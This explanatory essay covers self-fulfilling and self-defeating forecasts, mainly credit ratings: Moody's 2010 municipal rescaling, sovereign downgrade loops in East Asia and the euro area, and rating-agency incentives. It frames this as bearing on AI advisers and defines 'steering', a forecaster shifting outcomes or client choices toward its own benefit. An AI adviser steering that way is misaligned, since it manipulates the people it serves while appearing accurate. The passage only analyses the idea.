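# Forecasters chosen by markets that change what they forecast: the evidence, and what it implies for AI advisers

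## How can a forecast change what it forecasts, and how could anyone tell?

A performative forecast is one whose publication changes the probability of the event it describes. It is self-fulfilling if it makes the event more likely and self-defeating if it makes the event less likely. People read forecasts about themselves and act on them, whereas forecasting rain has no effect on the rain. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples of both kinds. If a model gives a patient a high chance of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted soon after discharge, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

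In finance, many people make forecasts of this sort professionally. Credit rating agencies grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay. Stock analysts predict company profits, and companies publish predictions of their own. Customers, employers and investors decide which of these forecasters prosper, and accuracy is only one of the things they care about. What a forecaster's market rewarded and whether its forecasts changed the outcome therefore have to be established separately. Both questions now apply to AI systems that people or firms consult before they act (AI advisers), because the companies that sell them compete for customers.

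### A forecast that is right either way

Suppose a company has a loan about to fall due, and its lenders rely on a single published estimate of its default risk. If the estimate is below 8%, they renew the loan, and the true risk is 5%. If it is 8% or more, they refuse, the company has to find cash quickly, and the true risk is 40%.

The agency would be correct whether it published 5% or 40%. A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it is a fixed point, and here there are two. If the agency published 20%, it would be wrong, because 40% of such companies would then fail. Learning from the mistake would do no good, because the agency would raise its estimate to 40% and stay there.

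If each agency covers a thousand companies like this one, 50 of the first agency's companies default and 400 of the second's. Both agencies' forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that defaults happen as often as the forecasts implied, yet the second agency's forecasts caused about 350 extra defaults. Its record can't reveal this, because we would need to know how many of the same companies would have defaulted after a forecast of 5%, and nobody published that forecast for them.

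The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, used it to mean a false belief that prompts behaviour that makes it true. The 40% forecast fits this definition because it was badly wrong about a company whose lenders were still willing to renew. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that the worst feature of such forecasts is that they produce no error signal. Forecasters ordinarily find a mistake when the outcome differs from the forecast, but a self-fulfilling forecast causes the outcome to match it.

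### From the 1954 theorem to performative prediction

Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that altered the thing forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the reply to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, found that a public forecast can in principle account for its own effect.

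R(p) is the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast is self-consistent if it comes true after publication, meaning that R(p) = p. Because R(p) lies between 0 and 1, the difference R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for at least one forecast, so a self-consistent forecast exists.

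The loan example has two fixed points despite its jump at 8%, so continuity is enough to guarantee a fixed point but isn't required for one. Smoothing out the jump adds a third. Suppose the true risk rises in a straight line from 5% to 40% as the published figure goes from 7% to 9%. Then a published risk of about 7.12% is also correct, but it is unstable, because publishing 7.2% makes the true risk 8.5%, and publishing 8.5% makes it over 31%.

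Jumps do more damage when publishing a higher risk lowers the true risk. Suppose a published risk of 8% or more brings in a rescuer, which cuts the true risk to 5%, while any lower figure leaves everyone complacent, and the true risk is 40%. Then no published number can be right. For example, 40% of companies would fail after a forecast of 5%, because no rescuer would come, but a forecast of 40% would bring in the rescuer and only 5% would fail.

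Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who may randomise can always produce calibrated forecasts, however outcomes respond to them, and can learn to do so efficiently from data. This works even in the rescue case, where the forecaster would publish just under 8% three times in 35 and exactly 8% the rest of the time. The default rate would then average 8%, as forecast. Such forecasts are honest in a narrow sense but of little use. Perdomo reaches a similar conclusion, that calibrated forecasts of this sort can explain none of the variation in outcomes, and adds that an observer who saw only the forecasts and the results might well conclude that the forecaster had no influence and was simply very good.

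Perdomo and co-authors introduced the modern definition in machine learning in 2020. Ordinary training takes a fixed body of data, D, and looks for the model θ with the smallest average error on it, Risk(θ, D). In performative prediction, the data depend on the model in use, so D becomes D(θ). The model is then judged by its performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is its average error on the data that result after people respond to it. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that result from using it. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Stability descends from the 1954 fixed point, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken it to an echo chamber.

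They also split the performative risk into two parts. Let φ be the model currently in use and θ a proposed replacement. Then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term measures how well the new model fits the world as it stands, and reducing it is learning. The bracket measures how far the new model shifts the world towards outcomes on which its own error is smaller, and reducing it is steering. More broadly, a forecaster steers when it changes the outcome, or a client's choice, to its own benefit, intentionally or not. In the loan example, both 5% and 40% are stable, and a forecaster graded on squared error does better at 5%, but only because 5% is closer to certainty. If refusal pushed the risk to 99%, the forecaster would score better by giving the forecast that ruined the company.

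### Forecasters who need customers

Rating agencies are the most formal of these forecasters. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Each publishes a letter grade for a borrower or a bond. Moody's grades run from Aaa through Aa1, Aa2, Aa3, A1 and so on down to default, in 22 steps called notches. Grades of Baa3 and above count as investment grade, and many funds may not invest in anything rated lower. Agencies often disagree by a notch or two. Cornaggia (2019), in *Investor Attention in Opaque Muni Markets*, gives the example of bonds from the city of La Crosse, Wisconsin, which S&P rated AA and Moody's rated A1, two notches lower.

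Stock analysts mostly work for brokers and investment banks. They publish estimates of a company's coming earnings, usually with advice to buy, hold or sell. Investors judge the company's results against the consensus forecast, which is the average or median of the current estimates. Guidance is a company's own public forecast of those results. It can be self-fulfilling because the managers who publish it also run the business and can put off spending to reach the number.

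Some forecasters are scored on accuracy by a formula, but one who depends on customers is rewarded for whatever brings them back, which need not be accuracy. King and Mertens list reasons unrelated to the evidence why people treat a prediction as credible: the forecaster has a grand reputation, the prediction is agreeable, others rely on it, it is available, or a procedure requires one. The last reason matters a good deal for credit ratings, because regulators wrote ratings into the rules for banks and insurers. *Ratings Reform* (2011) describes a split among critics of the rating agencies. One camp regards the agencies as gatekeepers and wants to reduce their conflicts of interest. The other thinks they sell a regulatory licence, and favours deregulation. If the second camp is right, an agency could keep selling ratings long after investors had stopped learning anything from them.

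In the loan example, a lender who subscribed to the agency that publishes 40%, refused to renew the loans, and then watched four in ten of the rejected companies collapse would feel well served and keep subscribing. The companies would much rather pay the agency that publishes 5%. Market selection, the process by which forecasters gain or lose customers, revenue and influence, could therefore favour either agency, depending on who pays, even if neither customer knows or cares which forecast did the damage.

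A warning can prevent what it predicts, which makes the person who gave it look wrong. If a teacher tells a student that she is going to fail, and she then studies and passes, the teacher looks like a poor judge, and the next student takes the teacher's warning less seriously. The same can happen in investing. Suppose an investor with a huge following announces that private equity, the business of buying and running companies away from the stock market, has become a bad investment. Followers pull their money out. The remaining funds have less to spend, so they buy only their best prospects, and their returns go up. The warning was correct when the investor gave it, but the higher returns make it look wrong. If audiences judge by results alone, influential forecasters will lose credit for the warnings that worked best, and those who foresee this have a reason to keep quiet.

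It is hard to say how often this happens. The audience has to act on a warning and then not realize that the warning was the reason nothing happened. A forecaster can avoid it by making the forecast conditional ("you will fail unless you study"), and people sometimes thank the person who alarmed them. With enough repetition, people may learn to allow for the effect. Investors probably can, but voters judging a government's preparations for a rare disaster get very few chances to learn.

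### The problem of proof

Suppose 40% of companies with bad credit ratings defaulted, compared with only 5% of those with good ratings. These figures are equally consistent with the rating agency ruining the companies it downgraded and with it only identifying the weak ones. They are hard to interpret because agencies and lenders read the same bad news. Suppose a factory closes, the agency cuts the company's rating, lenders pull back and the company fails. The lenders might have pulled back even without the downgrade.

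Houben (2019) notes in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing (Digest summary)* that investors may be following the ratings or may be looking at the same fundamentals as the agencies. The same difficulty arises with elections. Cunha, Ferreira and Silva (2018) note in *Can Credit Rating Agencies Affect Election Outcomes?* that good government can improve a city's rating and also get its politicians re-elected, so better ratings and re-election go together even if neither affects the other.

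A randomised experiment would settle the matter, and schools have seen one. In the 1960s Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave the children of an elementary school an intelligence test, picked about a fifth of them by lot, and told their teachers that the test had marked these children out for remarkable progress. Eight months later the chosen children had gained more in IQ than the others. (Reviewers have since warned against overstating the size of such effects.) No agency is going to hand out ratings by lot, so economists look for occasions when a forecast moved for some reason unconnected with the thing it forecast. They have found four main kinds:

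- A rule moved the rating. Agencies have generally been reluctant to rate a company above its own government, so a downgrade of the government can drag down its strongest companies too.
- An agency changed its scale, so that the letters moved while its opinions stayed put.
- Somebody made a mistake, as when S&P sent out a message in 2011 that wrongly implied France had lost its top rating.
- An analyst stopped covering a company for reasons that had nothing to do with it, such as a merger between two brokers.

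All four depend on the assumption that the accident could affect the outcome only through the forecast. The change of scale comes about as close to meeting that assumption as anything in finance.

### Moody's changes its scale

Until 2010 Moody's graded American municipal bonds, which are issued by states, cities, school districts and similar bodies, on a separate scale. It measured how likely an issuer was to need extraordinary support from a higher level of government to avoid default. The global scale, used for companies and countries, measured expected loss, which combines the chance of default with how much lenders would lose. The municipal scale was harsher, and Moody's said it existed to suit very cautious municipal investors. In March 2010 Moody's announced that it would move municipal bonds to the global scale, and it did so over four weeks in April and May. The change covered 69,657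 bonds with a face value of $2.2 trillion.

Each bond's adjustment depended on its sector and its old rating. Moody's worked these out from past default rates and losses, and published them beforehand in its *Rating Implementation Guidance* (2010). A selection:

| Old rating | General-obligation, water and sewer bonds | Public universities | Health care, housing, private universities |
|---|---|---|---|
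| Aaa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aa2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| A1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Baa1 | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| Ba1 and below | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A city's general-obligation bonds, which are backed by its power to tax, therefore rose three notches from Baa1 to A1, while a hospital with the same Baa1 rating kept it. Moody's told investors that the change "does not reflect an improvement in credit quality or a change in our opinion". Governing's *A Facelift for Muni Bonds* (2010) supports this statement, remarking on the paradox of higher grades for governments that were laying off staff and had used up their reserves.

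Researchers could therefore compare issuers whose ratings rose with issuers whose ratings did not, before and after the change, and attribute any new gap between them to the ratings. They could also check against S&P, which had always used a single scale. If the upgraded issuers' finances had really been improving, S&P should have raised its ratings of them too. In *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015) found no such increase.

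Bond prices responded to the change in ratings. *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen, 2018) concluded that ratings still mattered to investors and issuers, apart from any regulation that required them. Cunha and colleagues report its estimate that bonds upgraded by one notch returned about 50 basis points (half a percentage point) more than otherwise expected, and that bonds upgraded by two or three notches gained more. Houben's summary adds that yields fell most for the biggest upgrades, that the gap did not exist before the change, and that ratings were most informative to investors where other information was scarce. Adelino and colleagues found that upgraded issuers paid about 10 basis points less than the comparison group when they sold new bonds. Averaged by county, the saving was 32 to 42 basis points.

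One of two dissenting papers, *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?*, objects that Moody's had discussed the change since 2002 and had published its formula in advance, so for most bonds the upgrade itself carried little news, and investors who reacted to it were fixated on the letter. This objection has some force against the idea that ratings inform investors. But it strengthens the case that a rating can move a price by itself, since a price that moves when only the letter changes is a nearly pure example of that effect.

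Kriz and Xiao (2017), in *The Impact of Rating Recalibration on Municipal Bond Yield Spreads*, found that spreads, the extra yield over a risk-free bond, rose by about 15 basis points in the Aaa, Aa and A categories. This seems to directly contradict the main result, but they tracked categories rather than individual bonds, and the recalibration changed which bonds were in each category. When former A bonds join the Aa group, the group's average spread can rise even if every bond's spread falls. This probably explains most of the apparent contradiction. They also note that Fitch made a similar change in the same months, so some of the effect that other studies credit to Moody's may be due to Fitch.

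The upgrades also had effects beyond the bond market. In the 2015 working paper, counties with upgraded issuers sold 22% more new debt over the following three years than the comparison counties. Their local governments employed nearly 6% more people after the change, and private employment was about 3% higher, with the gains in shops, restaurants, schools and health care and no measurable gain in manufacturing. These percentages compare a county where Moody's upgraded every issuer with a county where it upgraded none, and most real counties differed by much less than that. The private-sector effect also drops to about 1% when the comparison includes only places that Moody's rated, and the estimated 10% rise in total wages looks too large given the estimated rise in jobs. The published article, by Adelino and colleagues in 2017, keeps the central finding that local governments spent more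 because a higher rating let them borrow more, and puts the cost at about $20,000 per job per year.

Cunha and colleagues also found that incumbents did better in elections in places where ratings had gone up. The effect appeared in the year of the change, before much new spending could have had an effect, and was stronger in states where Google searches for "credit rating" had surged. Voters seem to have given politicians credit for a change in Moody's rating scale. But the estimates are so large that they are hard to believe. Californian mayors whose cities went up gained 28% in vote share. In House and governors' races, the gain was 2% for each 10% increase in the fraction of local governments upgraded, which implies a gain of about 20% where Moody's upgraded all of them.

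However, a rating is a forecast of default or of loss, and an upgrade's effect on those is harder to determine. An upgraded city pays less interest, which makes default less likely, but it also borrows more, which makes default more likely. The higher rating could have been self-fulfilling or self-defeating, and local governments default so rarely that a few years of data would not show which.

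## Do sovereign downgrades help to cause the trouble they warn of?

National governments get into financial trouble more often than American cities do, and a downgrade can hurt them much more. Since the 1990s, politicians and economists have accused the rating agencies of deepening crises by downgrading governments during them. If they are right, those downgrades were self-fulfilling forecasts.

### The loop and the way out of it

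Suppose an agency cuts a government's rating from Baa3 to Ba1, which moves it from investment grade to junk. Funds that are not allowed to own junk bonds have to sell. Hanusch, Hassan and colleagues (2016), in a paper for the World Bank, note that international bond indexes may also drop the country, and funds that track those indexes sell too. Banks that keep the bonds may need more capital, and banks that pledge them as collateral for short-term loans may be able to borrow less against them. The selling lowers the bonds' price and raises their yield, so the government pays more interest on its next loan. This worsens its budget, which gives the agency a good reason to downgrade it again.

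A sovereign downgrade also hurts the country's banks and companies, because agencies are reluctant to rate them above their government, a practice known as the sovereign ceiling. Alsakka, ap Gwilym and Vu (2013), in *Bank and sovereign credit ratings during the European debt crisis*, found that sovereign downgrades strongly affected bank downgrades, especially when the sovereign fell by several notches at once. Banks that pay more for funding charge more for loans. Companies then invest less, the economy slows, and the government collects less tax.

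How fast this happens depends on how soon the debt falls due. If a government owes 80% of GDP and refinances a quarter of that debt each year, a rise of two percentage points in its yields adds 0.4% of GDP to its annual interest bill in the first year and 1.6% by the fourth. A government that had to refinance all of its debt within a year would pay the full 1.6% from the first year.

How far the loop runs depends on how much damage each notch of downgrade does. If each notch does enough damage to justify another 0.3 of a notch, a one-notch cut eventually grows to about 1.4 notches (1 + 0.3 + 0.09 and so on) and stops. If each notch does enough to justify a whole further notch, the cuts continue until the government defaults or somebody steps in. The same country can be in the first situation at one rating and in the second at another. *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies* (Ferri, Liu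 and Stiglitz, 1999) cites figures that Moody's compiled in October 1994, when typical yields ranged from 8% for Aaa bonds to 9% for Baa3 bonds. The next two notches down, which took a bond into junk territory, added another full point. Some of that increase reflects real differences in risk, but a jump this sharp could give a country two fixed points, one on each side of it.

A government can also react to a downgrade, or to the threat of one, by cutting spending or raising taxes. If this repairs its finances, the warning was self-defeating. Politicians have their own reason to react this way, because a downgrade can make them less popular. Ballard-Rosa, Loeffler and colleagues, in *Sovereign Credit Ratings, Economic Information and Executive Approval*, used 57 opinion surveys that happened to be under way when an agency changed a country's rating. People who answered just after a downgrade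 thought less of their leaders than those who answered just before, and the effect was larger among the less educated.

Sometimes the fear of a downgrade is enough to cause trouble. During the pandemic, the G20 countries offered poorer governments a temporary pause in repaying their debts to other governments. Some declined, giving the risk of a downgrade as a key reason. Ballard-Rosa and colleagues cite later research that found no sign of higher borrowing costs among the countries that accepted.

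Latvia went through both the loop and the recovery. Its economy shrank sharply in the global financial crisis, and S&P cut the country's rating to junk in early 2009. Fitch followed a quarter later. Hanusch and colleagues report that the extra yield on Latvia's short-term bills over the European average rose by a further 6.4 percentage points over the next two quarters. The bills then recovered long before the agencies raised their ratings. The budget went from a deficit of 7% of GDP in 2009 to a surplus of 0.1% by 2012, the year Latvia regained investment grade.

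This is weak evidence that the warning worked, because Latvia had been in an international rescue programme since the end of 2008 and its lenders were demanding spending cuts anyway. Very low interest rates in rich countries were also pushing money into emerging economies at the time. Tightening can also fail. Deep spending cuts can shrink the economy so much that the debt grows relative to GDP, which puts the government back in the loop it was trying to escape.

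### East Asia in 1997–98

In October 1997 Moody's rated South Korea A1, the fifth-highest grade. By the end of December it had cut the country six notches, to junk. It also cut Thailand five notches that year, to junk. By contrast, no country lost investment grade in the Mexican crisis of 1994–95.

Ferri and colleagues argued that these cuts went too far. They used data on 17 countries from 1989 to 1998 to build a statistical model that predicted a country's Moody's rating from its growth, inflation, budget, foreign trade, debt and level of development. Before the crisis, Moody's had rated Korea about two notches higher than the model did, and Thailand one or two notches higher. Afterwards the actual ratings fell much further than the predicted ones, which never dropped below investment grade for either country. Ferri and colleagues concluded that the agencies had missed the crisis, become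 excessively harsh to rebuild their reputations, and so made the crisis worse.

A gap between the model's rating and the agency's is evidence that the agency was wrong only if the model is good, and this one explained about 30% of the variation in ratings. It also used annual data. Korea's economy grew by more than 5% in 1997, so by that measure it still looked healthy when it had almost run out of foreign currency and had turned to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Analysts who knew this had good reason to rate Korea lower than the model did. But Ferri and colleagues got the same result from a second version that took account of short-term debt, which the agencies admitted they had neglected.

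In 1998 the predicted ratings fell towards the actual ones because the countries' economies had deteriorated. Ferri and colleagues suggest that this may have been a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the predictions would also have fallen if Moody's had seen the recession coming. Ferri and colleagues acknowledge at the end of the paper that they studied only how economic conditions affect ratings, not the reverse. The paper's best-known claim, that the agencies aggravated the crisis, therefore goes well beyond its evidence.

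Mora (2006), in *Sovereign credit ratings*, made the same kind of comparison and concluded that ratings were, if anything, sticky. They were too high before the crisis, about right during it, and slow to recover afterwards. Everyone therefore agrees that the agencies were too generous before the crisis. Whether they were too harsh once it began is disputed, and the answer depends on whose model of a deserved rating one believes. According to Kaminsky and Schmukler, Mora accepted in a 2001 paper that the agencies had exaggerated the boom and the slump, but questioned whether their downgrades had made borrowing more expensive or credit scarcer.

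Later work has mostly favoured Mora. In *State Dependence and Stickiness of Sovereign Credit Ratings*, Dimitrakopoulos and Kolossiatis (2016) allowed for ratings persisting from year to year, both because agencies are influenced by their own past decisions and because countries have lasting traits that no dataset records. They also found that ratings were sticky in East Asia.

The timing of downgrades also weakens the case that they cause crises. *The Role of Rating Agencies in Financial Crises*, a set of case studies of the worst-hit countries, found that most of the downgrades came very shortly before the crisis ended, and that some came after recovery had begun. Downgrades that late can't have started the crisis, though they could have prolonged it. Kraeussl (2000), in *Sovereign Ratings and Their Impact on Recent Financial Crises*, studied how bond yields and countries' access to foreign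 money responded to unexpected rating changes, and found that an abrupt downgrade did not necessarily intensify a crisis.

Ferri and colleagues cite Reisen and von Maltzan's *Boom and bust and sovereign ratings* (1999) as evidence that rating changes drove yields. But Reisen and von Maltzan found that rating changes and yields influenced each other. We would expect this if the feedback loop existed, and also if agencies and investors were reacting to the same bad news at slightly different speeds.

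### The euro area in 2010–12

The argument resumed when Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain got into difficulty. Gärtner, Griesbach and Jung compared ratings with economic conditions, as Ferri and colleagues had, and concluded in 2011 that the agencies had downgraded these four countries excessively. Dimitrakopoulos and Kolossiatis, using 62 countries, again found that ratings were sticky. As in East Asia, neither result can show whether the downgrades did harm, because a justified downgrade could still set off forced selling and investors could ignore an unjustified one.

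Bond prices offer more direct evidence. Aizenman, Binici and Hutchison (2013), in *Credit ratings and the pricing of sovereign debt during the euro crisis*, found that rating changes were associated with economically important changes in European governments' borrowing costs, even after controlling for many domestic and global conditions. Baum, Karpava and colleagues (2014), in *Credit Rating Agency Downgrades and the Eurozone Sovereign Debt Crises*, studied 2011 and 2012, the worst of the crisis, and found that downgrades raised French, Italian and Spanish yields and lowered German ones. No agency had changed Germany's rating, so the fall in German yields suggests that investors were moving money somewhere safer. These studies strongly suggest that investors paid attention to the agencies. But governments, banks and agencies were all producing bad news in the same weeks, and statistical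 controls can only partly separate the effects.

On 13 July 2012 Moody's cut Italy's credit rating by two notches, and the country's industry minister called the decision "unjustified and misleading". Less than two weeks later Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the ECB set out a scheme to buy the bonds of governments that accepted a reform programme, though it never bought any. Spain's ten-year yield fell from more than 7.5% in July to a little over 5% at the end of the year, and Italy's fell by about two percentage points.

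A guarantee would lower yields even without a panic, because lenders care who will pay them if the borrower can't. The fall in yields therefore doesn't prove that the earlier yields were pure panic, or that the promise moved these countries from a bad fixed point to a good one. But nobody ever had to use the guarantee, which favours the panic explanation. If Spain and Italy had been insolvent even at low interest rates, the ECB would sooner or later have had to buy their bonds or let them default. The same argument can't be made for Greece, which had so much debt that its private lenders had already taken large losses that March.

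Even if there was a panic, the agencies may not have caused it, because investors can frighten one another without them. In a more telling episode, S&P cut Spain's rating by two notches to the lowest investment grade in October 2012, yet Spain's yields ended the year lower. A downgrade that might have been dangerous in June did little harm once lenders believed that someone would support Spain.

### Two cleaner tests

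Agencies downgrade governments when things are going badly, which weakens almost all of this evidence. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) gets around this problem by using the sovereign ceiling. Suppose a government and a strong local company are both rated A2, and a slightly weaker company is rated A3. If the agency cuts the government to A3, the ceiling lowers the strong company to A3 too, while the weaker one can stay where it is. If the strong company then suffers more than the weaker one, its own finances are unlikely to be the reason.

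Almeida and colleagues matched 73 companies at or above the ceiling with similar companies below it in the same country and year. In the year of the downgrade, the companies at the ceiling cut their investment from 26.6% of their capital to 17.7%, while the comparison companies cut theirs by only 2.6 points. Bond yields also rose more for the companies at the ceiling, and there was weaker evidence that they borrowed less and issued more shares. The effects were larger where the downgrade raised banks' capital requirements more. This suggests that regulation was part of the mechanism, but a sample of 73 companies is too small to establish it.

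Almeida and colleagues matched the companies on government ownership and exposure to government spending, among other things, because a country's top-rated companies may have closer ties to the government and so suffer more from its troubles, whatever their rating. Their result is good evidence for one link in the loop, that a lower sovereign rating by itself reduces investment by some of the country's best companies. It doesn't show whether enough companies are rated at the ceiling for this to damage the government's own finances, and in most countries only a few are.

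The other test is S&P's false alarm about France's top rating, sent automatically to some of its subscribers on 10 November 2011. S&P issued a correction within about two hours and blamed a technical error. French ten-year yields rose by roughly a quarter of a percentage point that day. Nothing about France had changed, and neither had S&P's opinion, so the episode helps to isolate the effect of the message itself. But it was a bad day for European bonds generally. Italian yields had passed 7% the day before, and some of the rise in French yields would have happened anyway.

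The mistake is also a limited test of what downgrades do. Traders who believed the message would have assumed that S&P's analysts had found something wrong with France, so their reaction mixes the effect of the rating itself with respect for the analysis they imagined behind it. And two hours was too short to force pension funds to sell or to raise the government's interest payments. S&P did downgrade France the following January, after warning in early December that it might, and French yields barely moved.

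### How large is the effect?

Hanusch and colleagues studied the loss of investment grade, using data from 20 countries between 1998 and 2015. Eleven of the countries lost investment grade with at least one agency, and seven lost it with a second. The researchers estimated the rating that investors would expect from each country's economic conditions. They then tested whether falling to junk raised the yield on short-term government bills by more than could be explained by those conditions, the part of the rating that conditions didn't predict, and the central bank's interest rate. The first agency's downgrade to junk added an average of 1.38 percentage points to the yield. A second agency's downgrade added another 0.56 points, which was not statistically significant.

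The estimate of 1.38 is imprecise (a conventional margin of error runs from about 0.2 to 2.5), and there are two other reasons for caution. In most of the countries, yields had begun rising well before the downgrade, and annual data can't show what came first within a year. The effect also appeared only for ratings of foreign-currency debt, although governments mostly issue these bills in their own currency. Hanusch and colleagues think they may have had too few cases to detect an effect of local-currency ratings. Another possible explanation is that the foreign-currency downgrades coincided with something else that frightened lenders.

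Kladakis and Skouralis (2025), in *Sovereign credit rating downgrades and Growth-at-Risk*, looked at economic growth in 33 countries from 1990 to 2023. They were mainly interested in how bad things could get, so besides average growth they estimated its fifth percentile, the rate that growth should fall below only one time in 20. Their main estimates for growth over the following year, in percentage points, were:

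| What Moody's did | Average growth | Fifth percentile of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Downgraded the country | −1.11 | −2.95 |
| Upgraded the country | +0.76 | +0.45 |
| Changed the outlook to negative, with no change of rating | −0.38 (not significant) | −1.83 |

After a downgrade, the bad case got much worse and the average somewhat worse. The effect on the bad case peaked after about six quarters and was gone after eight. Downgrades of two or more notches had more than twice the effect of single-notch ones.

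The last row of the table is a reason to doubt that downgrades caused all of this. An outlook is an agency's statement of which way a rating may move. It doesn't normally oblige a fund to sell or a bank to find more capital, yet the fall in the fifth percentile after a negative outlook was more than half as large as the fall after a downgrade. An outlook might do harm by scaring investors, but a simpler explanation is that Moody's is fairly good at spotting economies in trouble. If so, much of the 2.95 points reflects Moody's forecasting skill rather than an effect of the forecast.

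Kladakis and Skouralis tried to rule this out by counting how often large banks' annual reports mentioned sovereign ratings, and using the count to predict downgrades. They argue that the reports mostly reflect the previous year's expectations, so the count is connected with future growth only through downgrades. This is hard to accept, because banks write more about sovereign ratings when they are worried about the economy, and their worries may be justified.

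Their comparison of periods is more suggestive. Before governments introduced new rules for rating agencies, mostly after 2008, a downgrade was associated with a fall of 5.0 points in the fifth percentile. Afterwards, the fall was 2.0 points. The rules were partly meant to make investors rely less on ratings. If downgrades only revealed trouble that was coming anyway, it isn't obvious why such rules would have weakened the association. But the earlier period includes the global financial crisis, and the ECB was more active in the later one, so the rules may not explain the difference.

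### Why the United States and France shrugged it off

On 16 May 2025 Moody's downgraded the United States, which lost its last top rating from a major agency. The yield on 30-year government bonds briefly rose above 5% on the next trading day and then fell back, and share prices ended the day almost unchanged. Fitch cut France from AA− to A+ that September, days after the French government collapsed, and S&P did the same in October. French yields moved by only a few hundredths of a percentage point after each downgrade. In 2011, when S&P became the first agency to downgrade the United States, share prices plunged but government bond yields fell, because frightened investors bought the bonds that S&P had downgraded.

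Investors learned little from either downgrade, since both countries' deficits had been in the news for years, and few had to sell because of it. France at A+ was still six notches above junk, and European rules let banks treat euro-area governments' bonds as risk-free whatever their rating. The United States borrows in a currency that its central bank can create, and investors who want a very large, easily traded stock of safe bonds have no other source. France can't create euros, but since 2012 investors have had reason to expect the ECB to step in against a panic.

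A country with none of these advantages is much more exposed. It may owe dollars, have to refinance within months, be rated one notch above junk and depend on lenders who can easily put their money elsewhere. Yet Kladakis and Skouralis found that downgrades had a large effect in developed countries and, in a separate analysis, no significant effect in developing countries, where one would expect the most damage. Only about a sixth of their data came from developing countries, so they could easily have missed an effect there. The developed-country result also depended heavily on countries such as Greece and Portugal during the years when Moody's rated them as junk. Those governments owed euros that they couldn't create, and for part of that time they had no reliable backstop, so their position was closer to Latvia's than to that of the United States.

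### The complaint from Africa

Many African governments believe that the agencies rate them lower than their economies deserve. Muchhala, Luna and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for developing countries as a whole in *Dancing to Their Tune*, written for the campaign groups Third World Network and Latindadd. They report that emerging and developing economies received more than 95% of the sovereign downgrades in 2020, and that agencies downgraded 56% of the African countries they rated. They argue that fear of a downgrade kept many African governments from borrowing abroad while rich countries were spending freely on the pandemic. They also object to how heavily the agencies' methods rely on the judgement of committees in rich countries and on income per person.

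The agencies' defenders deny that there is a bias. Moritz Kraemer, a former chief ratings officer of S&P, wrote in a 2024 reply cited by Ballard-Rosa and colleagues that recent data offered no evidence of bias. The figures for 2020 don't establish bias either, because the pandemic did more damage to governments that had little room to borrow, and an unbiased agency would also have downgraded more of them. Agencies can also reasonably consider income per person, since richer countries can usually raise more tax in an emergency.

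The usual test for bias is whether African governments default less often than other governments with the same rating. Zambia, Ghana and Ethiopia all defaulted between 2020 and 2023, and the agencies could cite them as proof that low ratings were deserved. But if a low rating makes default more likely, it also becomes more accurate, as the 40% forecast did in the loan example, so an accurate record would not show that the agencies caused no harm. Countries whose ratings changed for some accidental reason, as American cities' did in 2010, would provide better evidence, but nobody seems to have found an African case.

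At a United Nations conference in Seville in July 2025, governments called for ratings that were more accurate and looked further ahead. They also agreed to hold regular high-level meetings about credit rating agencies, and urged countries to consider rules that would reduce reliance on ratings.

### What the agencies stand to gain

A government that pays for its rating, like any other paying borrower, could press the agency to be generous. But many sovereign ratings are unsolicited, meaning the government didn't request them. Ballard-Rosa and colleagues say that the large agencies rate governments that ask and pay, and others in which there is "market interest". S&P's ratings of France and the United States in 2011 were unsolicited, so S&P had no fee from either government to lose by downgrading it.

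An agency has commercial reasons to rate a government that pays it nothing. Investors want to compare countries, and the agency needs a sovereign rating before it can use it to cap the ratings of banks and companies there, many of which do pay. Governments can also put pressure on an agency without paying it. Kladakis and Skouralis mention earlier research suggesting that agencies hesitate to downgrade a country because they fear political pressure and losing access to information. That would help to explain why ratings are slow to change, and why downgrades sometimes come late and all at once.

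Reputation probably matters more than fees here. Ferri and colleagues suggest that agencies can risk being lenient in a boom, when their reputations are high, but turn harsh after an embarrassing miss. They did not test this hypothesis. They also mention a simpler possibility, that investors notice large losses more than overall accuracy, which would give agencies a reason to lean towards pessimism at all times. An agency that keeps a high rating on a government that then defaults will be criticised in the newspapers for years, but if it downgrades a government too far and the country's finances then collapse, most of its customers will think it was right.

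## What happens to credit ratings when the rated party pays?

Governments that never ask for a rating have little influence over the agencies. A company or bank that sells bonds has much more, because it usually chooses and pays the agencies, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Under the older investor-pays arrangement, the agencies were paid by the people who bought the debt.

### From subscribers to borrowers

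John Moody published the first bond ratings in a 1909 book. No law required anyone to use them, but they still moved prices. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that yields rose by 14 to 26 basis points on bonds with unexpectedly low grades. Agencies sold ratings to investors for about sixty years, at first on a tiny scale. In *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*, Smith and Wright (2021) cite a 1974 report that put Moody's staff at no more than four people between 1920 and 1935.

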